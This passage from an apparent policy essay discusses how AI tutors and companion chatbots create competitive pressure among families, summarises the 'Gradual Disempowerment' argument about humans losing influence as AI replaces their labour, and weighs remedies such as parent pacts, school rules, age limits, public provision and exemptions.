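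It is much less clear that people's opinions converge. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who argued with an ordinary chatbot barely changed their minds, and the chatbot's position shifted more than theirs. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which analysed 4,088 conversations, about 44% of participants said that talking to a model had changed their views on political questions. But people can change their views in different directions, and the study found no sign that the conversations reduced the divide between political parties. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports that whole groups converged on extreme beliefs, but only in computer simulations.

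Parents can reduce this risk a little by choosing a tutor that asks for the child's own idea first. They have almost no reason to do more. A mother who chose a slightly worse tutor so that her daughter would think differently from her classmates would be putting her daughter at a disadvantage for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns of a much larger loss that also comes from many reasonable choices. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run them. A government that relies on taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, the government no longer needs people in this way, and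 people without wages have little to spend or bargain with, which makes it harder for them to steer. Nobody has to plan this, because each company replaces its workers to keep up with competitors and then uses its growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

Governments expanded public education partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, so a government that needed neither would have less reason to pay for good teachers. Pupils and parents might also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

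Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. In the past, harmful customs were limited because a community that ruined its members couldn't keep its customs going. Stories and beliefs that AI systems create and spread wouldn't depend on people in this way. As more social life runs through AI, staying out of it also puts people at a greater disadvantage, as it did for the families in the classroom example.

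Kulveit and colleagues expect that people would struggle to stop the process even if they noticed it, because the pressures in one system spread to the others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which describes itself as a "mechanism-based critique" of their scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a weakness, since the most worrying steps depend on AI replacing people in nearly every role. Another objection is that people could use AI to notice the problem and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough. An AI tutor that did exactly what every parent asked would indeed do nothing to reduce the competition among 400 families for 100 places.

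Restrictions on phones in schools offer some evidence on whether societies can respond. By early 2026, 34 American states and the District of Columbia had restricted or banned them, according to Bursztyn's policy brief. People did act together, but by then a child who started school in 2007, when Apple released the first iPhone, had already left school. It will take decades to test the claim that humanity could permanently lose influence. The early steps towards that loss are easier to check, such as whether pupils drop subjects because AI is good at them, or whether governments spend less on teachers.

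### Pacts, school rules, age limits and public provision

**Pacts between parents** can work without every family. In the classroom example, if 12 of the 21 families agree to do without the chatbot, each of their children has only nine classmates with one. Keeping the promise then costs a family $18, and breaking it costs $19. The other nine families would also do better to give up their chatbots. A pact of 11 would fail because each child would have ten classmates with a chatbot, and keeping the promise would cost more than breaking it. Wait Until 8th, an American pledge to delay smartphones, similarly takes effect once ten families in a child's grade have signed. Pacts work best where parents know and trust each other, so they are likely to leave out children whose parents never come to meetings.

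School rules also apply to those children, but only at school. Schools can also reduce competition over homework by grading work done in class, because an AI tutor at home then helps only if the child has learned something from it. A school that requires AI has to give families a real alternative. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that opting out isn't meaningful refusal if it leads to worse service or exclusion. For example, a child who has to sit in the library while the class works with an AI tutor has little real choice.

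Age limits, which some governments and companies already impose on AI companions, can prevent a trap from forming, but only if they are enforced. If ten children in a class have secret accounts, the pressure on the others returns. Limits are a poor remedy for the tutoring race, because they would also stop children from learning things that are useful regardless of what other children know.

Public provision suits tutors better. Giving every child a good tutor removes most of the advantage of buying one and keeps the gains in knowledge, though rich families can still buy something better. But if every school used the same model, children's work might become more alike, so it would be safer to fund several tutors and favour those that ask questions. Governments could also pay for things that make it easier to refuse a companion chatbot. In the classroom example, suppose an after-school club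 halved what a child loses for each classmate with a chatbot, from $2 to $1. Once two families gave up their chatbots, all the others would want to do the same.

Regulators can also require changes to the products. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in such a market can attract customers by making life worse for people who don't use its product. A rule against rewarding children for recruiting their classmates, for example, would reduce this pressure without taking the chatbot from anyone.

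### Families who would benefit

Any rule for a whole class or country will keep something useful from some children. Bursztyn and colleagues found that many students wanted TikTok and Instagram to exist, and they warn that shutting the apps down would harm those students. An AI companion might likewise help a lonely boy in a village with nobody his age. His parents could fairly object that the rule sacrifices his interests for the sake of children he has never met.

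Having no rule also sacrifices some children's interests, though less visibly. In the classroom example, all 21 families are worse off without one, so leaving the choice to each family isn't neutral. This doesn't justify every collective rule, because small gains for many children don't automatically outweigh a large loss for one.

Exemptions can often protect the children who would lose most. The class could exempt up to nine children before the other parents had a reason to buy a chatbot, and each exemption would cost every classmate only $2 a month. Confident, well-off parents may be better at getting exemptions, so a school should grant them on simple grounds, such as a doctor's letter or a disability that makes conversation difficult.

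The objection that limits hold some children back without helping others is strongest against limits on AI tutors. Stopping a girl from learning physics with software because other families can't afford it would make her worse off without teaching anyone else physics. The objection is weaker against limits on AI companions for small children, who would lose little by waiting until they are older. Between those cases, a partial rule is often fairer than a ban. If a lonely boy's school kept companions out of lessons and lunch breaks, he could still talk to his in the evening, and his classmates would have each other during the day.
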